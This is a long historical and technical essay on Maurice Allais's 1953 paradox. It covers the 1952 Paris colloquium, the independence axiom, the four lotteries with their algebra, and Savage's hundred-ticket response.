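# Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox: the original lotteries and their origin in Paris in 1952

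## The 1952 Paris colloquium and the theory Allais opposed

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between lotteries that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952 as an objection to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A lottery here is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The first choice is between lottery A, which gives 100 million francs for certain, and lottery B, which has an 89% chance of paying the same 100 million, a 10% chance of paying 500 million and a 1% chance of paying nothing. The second is between lottery C, which gives an 11% chance of 100 million and otherwise nothing, and lottery D, which gives a 10% chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing. Many people prefer A to B and D to C. This combination of preferences violates expected utility theory, but Allais held that a rational person might well have it.

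The American statistician Leonard Savage reckoned 350 francs to the dollar. At that rate, Heukelom (2014) notes in *A history of the Allais paradox*, 100 million francs was about $285,000 in 1952 money and 500 million was about $1.4 million. The sums matter to the example because lottery A guarantees a fortune, while lottery B carries a 1% chance of winning nothing.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

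The rule that Allais attacked goes back at least to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to the person choosing. The value of a lottery is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose someone's utility for money is the square root of the amount. A certain 100 francs has a utility of 10. A coin toss for 256 francs or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 16 + ½ × 0 = 8, so this person takes the 100 francs, although the toss pays 128 francs on average. Someone whose utility rises in proportion to money would take the toss. The theory allows any degree of caution, but a single set of utilities must account for all of a person's choices, and no set can account for choosing both A and D.

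The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. In an appendix added to the 1947 edition, they gave a new argument for the rule by deriving expected utility from axioms, which are simple conditions on preferences. Heukelom reprints the axioms. A person must be able to rank any two prospects, and the ranking must be transitive, so someone who prefers u to v and v to w also prefers u to w. If v is better than u, then a mixture giving some chance of each is better than u alone. If w lies between u and v in the ranking, some mixture of u and v is worse than w and some other mixture is better. Finally, a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as the same thing as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, an assumption called reduction of compound lotteries. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions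 chooses as if maximising expected utility.

The condition that Allais would go after does not appear on that list. It is the independence axiom, and it concerns what happens when someone mixes two lotteries with a third. Let p, q and r be lotteries and α a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Write αp + (1−α)r for the mixture that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. The axiom says:

p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r.

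The condition is that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. The economist Jacob Marschak stated it in 1950, and Paul Samuelson, then at MIT, stated it independently in 1952, according to the HET Website's history *The Early Debates*. Also in 1952, Edmond Malinvaud showed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms already implied it. Their notation hides this implication by writing indifference as equality, u = v. Two prospects between which a person is indifferent therefore become one object, and either can replace the other in any mixture.

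An example from HET Website shows how the axiom can be misread. One travel agency offers you a free ticket to Paris, another offers a free ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both agencies then change their offer to an 80% chance of the ticket and a 20% chance of vouchers for London theatres. Under the axiom, you should still choose the Paris agency. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but that doesn't matter because you get them instead of the ticket, never along with it. The case is harder if the vouchers are replaced with a film about Paris. Someone who has just missed a trip to Paris may spend the film regretting their bad luck, and may prefer the London agency for that reason. Here the prize they missed does seem to affect how they value the one they got, which the axiom doesn't allow for. Allais and Samuelson disagreed over whether a rational person's preferences may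 depend on such an effect.

### The colloquium

The Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique (CNRS), the French state research body, held its colloquium on the theory of risk in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. The economist Bertrand Munier, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022), names Allais and Georges Darmois as its organisers. The mathematician Georges Guilbaud edited the proceedings, published in 1953 as *Econométrie*, which include the discussions as well as the papers. The fullest study of the proceedings is *The Allais paradox* (2019) by the philosopher of economics Philippe Mongin, which works through the exchanges speaker by speaker.

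Nearly all the Americans present defended expected utility theory, so Allais called its defenders the American school. Savage and Samuelson did most of the arguing. Marschak supported them in discussion, and Milton Friedman gave a paper. Mongin (2014) records in *Le paradoxe d'Allais* that Kenneth Arrow took only a limited part. The label was not quite accurate, since the Italian Bruno de Finetti also sided with them, though less prominently, and the Norwegian Ragnar Frisch was mildly favourable. Their opponents were three Frenchmen, Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. All three had trained as engineer-economists, and Massé and Morlat worked for the electricity company Électricité de France. Allais gave two papers, one of them on individual choice under risk, and repeatedly brought the discussion back to his disagreement with the Americans. In his closing address, Frisch named only Allais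 as speaking for the dissenters.

Savage presented a draft of the system that became his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. Savage started from preferences between acts whose results depend on uncertain events, and derived both utilities and probabilities from those preferences. His counterpart to the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which a person choosing between two acts should ignore the events in which both give the same result. The two conditions are not mathematically equivalent, but people at the colloquium treated them as interchangeable, and Allais later did too. He aimed his lotteries at what he called Savage's principle, although they specify probabilities and so bear on the independence axiom.

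Samuelson's paper gave an axiom system similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with independence as an explicit and central axiom. He had only recently come to accept expected utility. Between mid-April and early May 1950 he had written three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. Savage, Friedman and Marschak tried to persuade him by letter. Friedman and Savage had argued that expected utility could explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets, if the utility curve bends the right way. Samuelson was unimpressed and answered that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal." According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a blog post that summarises Moscati's article, one sentence in a letter from Savage won him over. Savage wrote that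 any sane person prefers action II to action I if II turns out at least as well in every possible event and better in some event.

On a quick reading, that sentence states a principle of dominance that Allais also accepted. It implies independence only if the things that "turn out" can themselves be lotteries that have not yet been drawn. Allais disputed this extension in Paris.

### A dispute about rationality

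Both sides agreed on more than later accounts suggest. Early in the week, Marschak distinguished a descriptive use of the theory (how people do choose) from a normative one (how a rational person should choose). He said that only the normative use was defensible as it stood, and that the theory was "too rigid" to describe behaviour. Savage introduced his axioms as principles that nobody would want to violate deliberately, and claimed only that real behaviour sometimes agrees with them. When Allais remarked that Savage freely conceded the theory did not apply to real men, Savage did not object. Samuelson more bluntly called the hypothesis "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how people behave, but said he would defend its normative interest. Allais was delighted. He told the meeting that the question was whether a rational man should follow the rule, and that "the problem lies here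 and nowhere else."

Friedman was the exception. In a paper that largely repeated his 1948 work with Savage, he tried to steer the discussion towards empirical generalisations, but the paper drew only terse comments.

These passages, which Mongin collects, are strong evidence against a story that decision theorists still tell, in which the Americans first offered expected utility as a description of behaviour and retreated to calling it a norm after Allais presented his counterexamples. Marschak and Samuelson had given up the descriptive claim before anyone at the colloquium is known to have seen the lotteries. The story fits Savage a little better, since he defended the theory as a description in 1948, but he too had mostly moved to the normative view by May 1952. Heukelom reads the quarrel differently. In his account, Allais and Samuelson both treated every axiom as an empirical claim that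 observation can refute, while Savage and Friedman did not. This fits Samuelson's position in 1950, when he mocked the theory as a Ptolemaic system, but it is hard to reconcile with what he told the colloquium two years later.

### Samuelson's argument and Allais's reply

If the question was what a rational person should do, the independence axiom needed a justification. Samuelson argued roughly as follows. You prefer p to q, and you must choose between two mixtures that depend on a coin toss. Heads gives you p in one mixture and q in the other, while tails gives you r in both. If the coin lands tails, you get r whatever you chose, so tails gives you no reason to favour either mixture. If it lands heads, you get p or q, and you prefer p. The coin can't land both ways, so you should choose the mixture that contains p.

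According to Mongin, Allais was the only participant to point out that Samuelson's argument concerns two different moments. Samuelson infers what you should want before the coin toss from what you will want after it. But before the toss you are choosing a whole mixture, and r may go better with p than with q. Suppose p is 100 million francs for certain. The mixture is also a certainty if r is 100 million, but it is a gamble if r is nothing. The certainty in the first case depends on both branches together, so you miss it if you consider only what happens on heads. In Allais's terms, the equivalence of two prospects "ex post" does not guarantee their equivalence "ex ante".

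This reply shows that Samuelson needed a further premise, that preferences before a draw should match preferences after it. It doesn't show that the premise is false, and the premise has some appeal. A person who picks the mixture with q, knowing that she would rather have p if the coin lands heads, is choosing a plan that she will want to abandon halfway through. Allais needed to explain why that should not trouble her. Mongin sees in this exchange the outline of a debate that decision theorists took up seriously only decades later, when Mark Machina defended such choices in 1989.

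Mongin adds his own objection, that the independence axiom concerns only probabilities, whereas Samuelson's argument depends on a physical set-up in which the same toss settles both mixtures. If each mixture has its own coin, the probabilities are unchanged, but one coin may yield r while the other yields q, so the step "you get r whatever you chose" fails. A defender of Samuelson can fairly answer that if only the probabilities matter to your preference, the set-up makes no difference, and the argument need only work for one set-up. The objection therefore has force only for someone who doubts that lotteries with the same probabilities are always interchangeable, and Allais did not press that doubt.

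Samuelson restated his argument in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (Samuelson 1952), published in the journal *Econometrica* that October. He did not mention Allais's objection.

### The lunch, the memoir and the article

The best-known event of the week took place away from the sessions. According to Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Allais put two hypothetical choices to Savage during a lunch break, and Savage's answers broke one of the axioms of his own theory. In 1954, having converted the prizes into dollars, Savage acknowledged that he had immediately preferred A to B and D to C when he first saw the lotteries, and that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to those choices. He then explained why he had changed his mind.

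The proceedings of the colloquium record neither the four lotteries nor any of the other counterexamples that made Allais famous. They do record one counterexample from Massé and Morlat's paper and another that Morlat gave in discussion, in which the worst outcome was the guillotine. Allais's lotteries first appear in a memoir that he worked on during the summer of 1952. Guilbaud's volume includes the memoir alongside the proceedings, so many readers have wrongly thought that Allais presented the paradox at the meeting.

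So the paradox existed by the end of that summer. For its earliest possible date, historians rely on a 2005 study of the sequence of events by Sophie Jallais and Pierre-Charles Pradier. Jallais and Pradier accept the common view that the questions Allais asked Savage over lunch were the lotteries of the paradox, and they think it unlikely that the lotteries had circulated before then, although Allais sometimes hinted otherwise. Mongin follows them but says only that Allais confronted Savage with "one or several choice problems". Dietrich and his co-authors draw on the same historians, so their account is not independent confirmation.

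The inference is reasonable but not certain. In his sentence, Savage reports that he fell for the lotteries when he first saw them, but he doesn't mention lunch. He could have first seen them on paper, since he and Allais wrote to each other throughout 1952. Heukelom lists eight letters from Allais in Savage's papers, dated from 21 March to 30 December, including two from the fortnight after the colloquium, and Allais later sent Savage a long questionnaire. Savage also may not have been the only person Allais tested. Munier, in the passage that Conversable Economist quotes, writes that Allais put the questions to several participants.

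Whether Allais took the idea from Morlat is just as uncertain. The dates make it possible, and the two examples have a similar structure. But Jallais and Pradier found that French mathematical economists commonly invented such cases as an exercise at the time, and neither Massé nor Morlat left any testimony about this.

Allais had good reason to turn to examples that summer. His general and mathematical arguments at the colloquium had not persuaded Savage or Samuelson, and the less committed listeners had been merely polite. Near the start of the memoir he says, in effect, that he is writing it to refute Savage more thoroughly than he had in May. The memoir has two parts, a "positive theory" of choice under risk and a critique of the American school's axioms. From it he extracted the article that *Econometrica* published in French in October 1953, Allais (1953), *Le Comportement de l'Homme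 Rationnel devant le Risque*. The article includes the whole critique, with the paradox, but only part of the positive theory, a loss that Allais regretted in print. It became the standard citation. The complete memoir did not appear in English until 1979, when Allais included a translation in the volume he edited with the Norwegian economist Ole Hagen.

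## The two pairs of lotteries and why the common choices contradict the theory

The lotteries in Allais's 1953 article have three possible results: 500 million francs, 100 million francs and nothing. The table gives the chance of each result and the expected value (the average winnings, weighted by probability) in francs and 1952 dollars, at Savage's rate of 350 francs to the dollar.

| Lottery | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing | Expected value in francs | In dollars |
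|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – | 100 million | about $286,000 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% | 139 million | about $397,000 |
| C | – | 11% | 89% | 11 million | about $31,000 |
| D | 10% | – | 90% | 50 million | about $143,000 |

On average, B pays 39 million more than A, and D pays 39 million more than C. The gaps match because moving from A to B involves the same trade as moving from C to D. You give up an 11% chance of 100 million for a 10% chance of 500 million and an extra 1% chance of nothing. Expected utility theory allows a cautious person to refuse this trade and a bolder person to accept it, but each must make the same choice in both pairs. Someone who chooses A and D violates the theory by refusing the trade in the first pair and accepting it in the second.

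### The algebra

Let u(x) be the utility of x million francs. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The only unknown is then u(500).

A person who prefers A to B has

1 > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.

Subtracting 0.89 from both sides gives 0.11 > 0.10 × u(500), so u(500) is below 1.1.

A person who prefers D to C has

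0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × 1,

so u(500) is above 1.1. No number is both, and so no utility function fits the two preferences together. Choosing B and C leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. The theory permits only A with C, or B with D.

The argument assumes that the choices reveal real preferences. Someone for whom u(500) is exactly 1.1 is indifferent within each pair, and could pick A and D without breaking any rule. Mongin points out that Allais and his opponents all took for granted that choices match preferences. The two choices contradict the theory, not each other, and "paradox" is a convenient name for that conflict. The name came into regular use with Allais and Hagen's 1979 volume.

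People seem to choose A out of caution, but no utility function, however cautious, can explain choosing both A and D, because caution only changes the value of u(500). If utility is the square root of the sum, 500 million is worth about 2.24 times as much as 100 million, and the person takes B and D. If utility is the twentieth root, 500 million is worth only about 1.08 times as much, and the person takes A and C. As caution increases between these two cases, the choice in the first pair changes from B to A at the same point as the choice in the second pair changes from D to C. More elaborate curves, such as Friedman and Savage's, don't help either, because the lotteries involve only three results and the shape of the curve between them is irrelevant.

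Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, traces this rigidity to a property he calls linearity in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from 100 million to nothing always lowers expected utility by the same amount, whether it raises the chance of nothing from 0% to 1% or from 89% to 90%. His diagram plots the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of the top prize on the vertical axis. A is at the origin, B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The four points form a parallelogram, and the lines from A to B and from C to D both have a slope of 10.

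An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person likes equally. For anyone who maximises expected utility, these curves are parallel straight lines, which are steeper for more cautious people. Such a person prefers A and C if the slope is above 10, and B and D if it is below 10. Someone who prefers A and D must have steep curves near A and flatter ones near C, a pattern that Machina calls fanning out.

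### The common consequence

The algebra counts against expected utility theory as a whole. To connect the contradiction with the independence axiom, Mongin reconstructs Allais's reasoning with the help of a fifth lottery. Let L give 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of playing L is then a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 and 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01. This allows us to rewrite all four lotteries:

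| Lottery | With probability 11% | With probability 89% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | L | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | nothing |
| D | L | nothing |

The last column is the common consequence, the part that both options in a pair share. It is 100 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Savage later made it visible by imagining the lotteries as a hundred numbered tickets. The independence axiom now applies twice:

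1. You prefer A to B. In the rewritten form, you prefer an 11% chance of 100 million to an 11% chance of L, when the other 89% gives 100 million either way.
2. By independence, the shared 89% makes no difference. You must therefore prefer 100 million for certain to L.
3. Now mix each of these with an 89% chance of nothing. By independence again, you must prefer an 11% chance of 100 million to an 11% chance of L.
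4. Those two mixtures are C and D, so you must prefer C to D.

Under the axiom, then, the choice in both pairs depends only on whether a person prefers 100 million for certain or L, which has about a 9% chance of paying nothing. The figure of 1.1 comes from the same comparison, because the expected utility of L, 10/11 × u(500), equals the utility of 100 million exactly when u(500) is 1.1.

### Reduction of compound lotteries

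Allais offered B as a single draw with three possible results, while the rewritten B is a draw that may lead to a second draw, L, which he never offered anyone. The derivation treats the two versions of B as equivalent, and does the same for D. This assumption is called reduction of compound lotteries.

In Mongin's example, one lottery gives x with probability ¼ and y with probability ¾, another gives x with probability ¾ and y with probability ¼, and you have an even chance of playing either. Your overall chance of x is ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½. The usual mathematics defines a lottery by its final probabilities, so this two-stage arrangement is the same lottery as a plain even chance of x or y. A real person may get the multiplication wrong, or may get it right and still care about the number of draws.

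Suppose a woman prefers 100 million for certain to L and dislikes having her hopes raised and then dashed. She obeys independence between two-stage lotteries, so she prefers an 11% chance of 100 million to an 11% chance of playing L. But she likes D better as a single draw than as an 11% chance of playing L, because in a single draw she can't win the first stage and lose the second. If that preference is strong enough, she picks D over C. She can also pick A over B, and so show the Allais pattern by violating reduction rather than independence.

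Supporters of expected utility in the early 1950s mostly built reduction into their definition of a lottery. Mongin notes that Friedman and Savage mention it in a single passage of their 1952 article. Samuelson was the exception. He first constructed compound lotteries and then stated explicitly that they reduce to simple ones. Allais doesn't mention the assumption, but he seems to accept it, since he describes the people who choose A and D as well acquainted with the calculus of probabilities. If such people also treat lotteries with the same final probabilities as equivalent, their choices violate independence.

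For other people, the choices alone cannot show which assumption failed. Mongin compares this with a problem that the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described. An experiment can contradict a set of assumptions taken together, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. Most decision theorists have given up independence. Mongin suspects they did so mainly because alternatives to expected utility are mathematically easier to build if reduction is kept. That is a fair reason for choosing a research programme, but weak evidence about why people choose A and D.

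A minority has questioned assumptions other than independence. Uzi Segal argued in 1990 for dropping reduction and keeping a weaker form of independence. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators questioned a step that looks even more innocent, rewriting A's certain 100 million as an 11% chance and an 89% chance of the same sum. People may respond differently to the two descriptions. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes that the whole dispute between Allais and Savage can depend on reduction and transitivity instead of independence. Transitivity matters because the derivation links several comparisons. If you prefer A to B, and B is exactly as good as its two-stage version, you need transitivity to conclude that you prefer A to the two-stage version.

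Expected utility theory still cannot describe someone who prefers A and D. The algebra with u(500) shows this by applying the formula directly to Allais's lotteries, without using L or a second draw.

### The general form and Morlat's guillotine

In their contribution to the 1979 volume, MacCrimmon and Larsson named the algebraic form behind Allais's numbers "common consequence". Decision theorists have since widened the form. The wider version uses a probability α, a sum of money x, a lottery Q that may pay more or less than x, and two further lotteries, M and M′. M must be better than M′, meaning that for any amount, M gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

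| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | x with probability α, otherwise M | Q with probability α, otherwise M |
| Second pair | x with probability α, otherwise M′ | Q with probability α, otherwise M′ |

Independence requires people to choose the first option in both pairs or the second option in both. In the common consequence effect, they instead choose x in the first pair and Q in the second. In Allais's case, α is 0.11, x is 100 million, Q is L, M is 100 million for certain and M′ is nothing. The general form does not require A to be certain, because M can itself be a gamble. On Machina's reading, people are willing to bear less risk in the rest of the lottery when the shared part would give them a better result.

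The counterexample that Morlat put to the colloquium in May 1952 has much the same structure, and it contains no certain option. Mongin reproduces the figures:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1 million francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| First pair, riskier | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Second pair, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Second pair, riskier | 50% | – | – | 50% |

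At Savage's exchange rate the prizes are about $3, $6 and $2,900. Morlat said that many people he had asked, who had a reputation for being reasonable, chose the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. When the risk of death is already about half, 49% and 50% look very similar, and a survivor would be much richer with the million. Morlat himself didn't think these choices were unreasonable.

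To find the common consequence, take a 48% chance of 1,000 francs out of both options in the first pair. The safer option has 52% left: 1% for the guillotine, 1% for 1,000 francs and 50% for 2,000 francs. The riskier one has 2% for the guillotine and 50% for the million. Now take a 48% chance of the guillotine out of both options in the second pair, and exactly the same remainders appear. So the common consequence has probability 0.48, and the only difference between the pairs is that it is 1,000 francs in the first and death in the second. (In the general form, α is 0.52 and a lottery takes the place of the sum x.)

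The utilities conflict as they did before. Give the guillotine a utility of 0 and survival with 1,000 francs a utility of 1. Taking the safer option in the first pair means

0.49 + 0.50 × u(2,000 francs) > 0.48 + 0.50 × u(1 million francs),

so the million is better than 2,000 francs by less than 0.02. Taking the riskier option in the second pair means

0.50 × u(1 million francs) > 0.01 + 0.50 × u(2,000 francs),

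so the million is better by more than 0.02. A horror of death can't explain this combination, because a person who would accept no extra risk of death for money would take the safer option in both pairs. A defender of expected utility might reply that Morlat's respondents were rounding. Moving to the riskier option adds one death in a hundred in both pairs, though the addition is harder to notice next to 49%. Savage cited the example in 1954 alongside Allais's. Allais himself, as far as Mongin knows, never mentioned it.

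In his article, Allais immediately followed the paradox with another counterexample, aimed at what he called Samuelson's substitution principle, a condition very close to independence. Mongin remarks that Allais had this time targeted the right axiom, but later writers mostly forgot the example. A simpler relative of it is now known as the common ratio effect, a name that also comes from MacCrimmon and Larsson. In the first pair of options, one gives a smaller prize with a higher probability and the other a larger prize with a lower probability. In the second pair, the prizes stay the same and both probabilities are multiplied by the same fraction. Under expected utility, with u(0) = 0, this multiplies the value of both options by that fraction, so it cannot change their order. The lotteries above include an example of such pairs, since multiplying the chances of winning by 0.11 turns 100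 million for certain into C and L into D. Someone who prefers the certain 100 million to L but D to C shows the common ratio effect. Allais's original example had a more complicated structure, and Mongin knows of no experiment that has used it.

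## Allais's case that the choices are rational, and Savage's answer

Savage worked through the algebra of the lotteries and found the same contradiction as Allais. They disagreed about whether to revise the preferences or the theory.

Allais argued in four steps in his 1953 article and introduced the lotteries only in the last. Mongin, who reconstructs the steps, is surprised that later decision theorists paid them so little attention. Allais starts from the position the Paris discussion had reached, that the theory fails as a description and the question is whether a rational person must follow it. Deriving the theory from axioms can't settle this, because one can then ask whether a rational person must obey the axioms. Marschak had all but closed the question in 1950 by defining rational behaviour as obedience to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which makes anyone who chooses A and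 D irrational by definition.

### A minimal definition of rationality

Allais therefore needed a definition of rationality that did not presuppose expected utility. He started from the idea that a rational person has consistent ends and uses suitable means to reach them, and drew three conditions from it. The person must rank lotteries in order of preference. They must use objective probabilities where these exist, since people who ignore them tend to fail in practice. Their preferences must also respect dominance, which Allais called the axiom of absolute preference.

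Suppose lottery X gives a 50% chance of 100 francs and otherwise nothing. Lottery Y gives a 50% chance of 100 francs, a 25% chance of 20 francs, and otherwise nothing. Y gives at least as good a chance as X of winning any given sum or more, and a better chance of winning 20 francs or more (75% against 50%). Y therefore dominates X, and it would be foolish to prefer X.

In both of Allais's pairs, neither lottery dominates the other. A is more likely than B to pay at least 100 million (100% against 99%), but B is more likely to pay 500 million (10% against 0%). Similarly, C is more likely than D to pay at least 100 million, but D is more likely to pay 500 million.

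One simple rule meets all three conditions and still leads to A and D. It scores each lottery by averaging its expected winnings and its worst possible result. In millions of francs, A scores 100, B scores 69.5, C scores 5.5 and D scores 25. The rule ranks all lotteries and uses the probabilities. It also respects dominance, because moving to a dominating lottery raises the expected winnings and cannot lower the worst result. The rule is crude, since a one-in-a-billion chance of nothing lowers the worst result as much as an even chance would. But it proves Allais's point that his three conditions do not imply expected utility theory.

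The Americans could reply that Allais had merely chosen a shorter list of conditions than theirs. His three conditions don't follow strictly from the idea of consistent ends and suitable means, so he too was partly stipulating what rationality is. He could answer that his definition was less demanding than theirs, but that is only a difference of degree. Mongin conjectures that Allais foresaw this objection and added the last step of the argument to meet it.

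### People generally held to be rational

The last step in Allais's case is what he called the experimental definition of rationality. In *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, Jallais, Pradier and Teira quote his instruction to observe "men whom one has reason in other respects to believe act rationally". He had in mind people of high scientific standing who knew probability theory well. He argued that if such people choose A and D, supporters of expected utility have to show that these people are irrational rather than assume it.

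Others had appealed to the choices of sensible people long before Allais. Daniel Bernoulli had recommended expected utility partly because it agreed with what experienced merchants did when they insured cargo. In the 1780s the Marquis de Condorcet objected that a reasonable merchant first makes nearly sure he will keep enough for his family to live on, which Bernoulli's formula leaves out. Allais, a mining engineer by training, had a similar view of business. When the Mining Research Office of Algeria asked his advice on exploration in 1953, he recommended a compromise between the expected gain and the probability of ruin.

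The problem with this method is choosing the experts. Jallais and colleagues point out that deciding whom to count as wise is already a judgement about how people should choose, and that successful people may owe their success to luck. A reputation in mathematics is even weaker evidence, since it shows skill with theorems more than good sense about money. Allais also overstated his results. He sometimes claimed that everyone he tested at the colloquium made choices that violate expected utility, but from his own later account Jallais and colleagues can confirm only Savage, de Finetti, Malinvaud and the British economist George Shackle. Shackle had opposed expected utility since 1949, so his answer is unsurprising, but de Finetti's is stronger evidence because he was on the American side.

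This experimental step bears on the dispute between Heukelom, who takes Allais to have treated the axioms as empirical claims, and Mongin, who reads the paradox as a normative argument. Mongin asks why Allais would have wanted to refute a description of behaviour that he and nearly all his opponents had already given up. Mongin is right about Allais's aim. Allais's article is about "the rational man", and he wrote in it that some implications of Savage's principle could be "entirely irrational" for certain people, which makes no sense as a criticism of a description of behaviour.

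But Heukelom's reading fits Allais's method. Allais thought observation could refute an axiom, provided the people he observed were rational. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), he explains that he ran his 1952 survey "to test empirically the conflicting doctrines regarding rational behaviour". Jallais and colleagues account for this mixture of description and judgment by comparing "rational" with "cruel", a word used to do both at once. If they are right, evidence about what sensible people do can bear on what one should do, and Allais need not be read as either purely normative or purely descriptive.

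### Allais's reasons for choosing A and D

Allais defends the choices mainly by appealing to the value of certainty. A very prudent person takes A over B because only A guarantees a fortune. Neither C nor D offers a guarantee, and both will probably pay nothing, so the same person may decide by the average winnings and take D. In the Nobel lecture, Allais calls this a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty" and says that the paradox is only apparent.

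Discussing the article's next counterexample, Allais adds an argument he had made against Samuelson in Paris, that the chances in a lottery can complement one another, so a person can't value them separately. In A, an 11% chance of 100 million brings the total up to certainty, while in C it is the only chance of winning anything. This argument is more general than the appeal to certainty, and it can cover Morlat's guillotine, where no option is safe. But by itself it comes close to denying the independence axiom in different words. Someone who relies on it still has to explain why these particular chances complement one another, and for A the explanation is again that they add up to a certainty. Mongin notes that several of Allais's later texts leave complementarity out.

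Allais's positive theory of choice offers a fuller explanation. It starts from psychological value, the strength of a person's satisfaction with a sum of money, which he believed one could measure without mentioning risk. He would ask, for example, whether your preference for inheriting 10 million over nothing is stronger than your preference for inheriting 150 million over 10 million. Enough such answers give a scale. The utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory come instead from choices between lotteries. If a woman turns down a fair bet, her utility curve bends, but one cannot tell from the bend whether extra money adds little to her satisfaction or she dislikes risk. Most of Allais's opponents accepted this because they did not claim to measure strength of satisfaction.

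Allais thought that the expected utility formula made sense only with psychological values in it. He objected that the result then depends only on the average of those values, not on their spread around it. A simple formula, not Allais's own, shows how accounting for spread can produce the Allais pattern. It scores each lottery by its average psychological value minus a fifth of the standard deviation, with 100 million given a value of 1 and 500 million a value of 1.3.

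| Lottery | Average value | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |
| B | 1.02 | 0.136 | 0.993 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.313 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.13 | 0.390 | 0.052 |

Moving from A to B or from C to D raises the average by 0.02. But the first move adds 0.136 to the spread, while the second adds only 0.077 because C is already very risky, and the person therefore takes A over B and D over C.

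The same formula shows why Allais needed the dominance condition. A free ticket with a 1% chance of 100 million has an average value of 0.01 and a spread of about 0.1, so it scores about −0.01, while having no ticket scores 0. A person following the formula would refuse the free ticket, which no rational person would do. Allais's theory therefore lets spread affect choices only in ways that never lead a person to reject a dominating lottery.

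Within that limit, Allais thought people were free to choose how much risk to take. He wrote that "it would be improper to brand a cautious man irrational" for accepting a lower average payoff in return for less spread, and he said the same of someone who enjoys risk and accepts a lower average for a chance of a very large gain. Marschak had argued in 1951 that people who maximise expected utility will almost certainly do best in the long run. Allais replied that most risky decisions are isolated events. This is a good reply for his own lotteries, because few people are offered a chance at 100 million francs more than once.

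### What the reasons support

Mongin separates two conclusions that Allais tended to conflate. The weak conclusion is that a rational person may depart from expected utility theory, and the strong one is that in some situations a rational person must.

Allais's reasons support only the weak conclusion. Caring about certainty or spread is a taste, like valuing a second million less than the first, and consistency neither requires nor forbids it. The minimal definition of rationality doesn't support the strong conclusion either, because anyone who maximises expected utility meets all three of its conditions. But the weak conclusion was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed in Paris that the axioms followed from the notion of rationality under risk.

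Mongin finds a possible argument for the strong conclusion in Allais's description of the rational man, who chooses after full reflection and doesn't change his mind when an opponent argues with him. Mongin takes this to mean that he bases his choices on general rules he is prepared to defend. If his rule is to protect a guaranteed fortune and otherwise go by the average winnings, he must choose A and D, and choosing C would be a lapse. This conclusion applies only to people who have adopted such a rule. On this reading, Savage's first answers are also poor evidence for Allais, since Savage took them back once he had thought about them.

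### Savage's hundred tickets

Savage answered Allais in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. He changed the prizes to $500,000 and $2.5 million and kept the probabilities. He took the example seriously, writing that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to lead him astray and decide by reflection, in each case, whether to keep his first impression or accept what the theory implies.

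Savage also gave a fair account of why people, himself included, are drawn to A and D. The chance of a very large fortune doesn't seem to make up for even a small risk of losing a large one. In C and D the chances of winning look nearly the same, so the bigger prize decides. He then imagined carrying out the lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
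|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

If the draw produces a ticket from 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Savage's choice then makes no difference, so he considered only tickets 1 to 11. On those tickets A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Both decisions therefore depend on whether he would exchange an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He found that he would keep the gift, so he still preferred A to B but now preferred C to D. He wrote that in reversing his preference between C and D he had "corrected an error". If he had preferred the gamble to the gift, the same reasoning would have led him to B and D.

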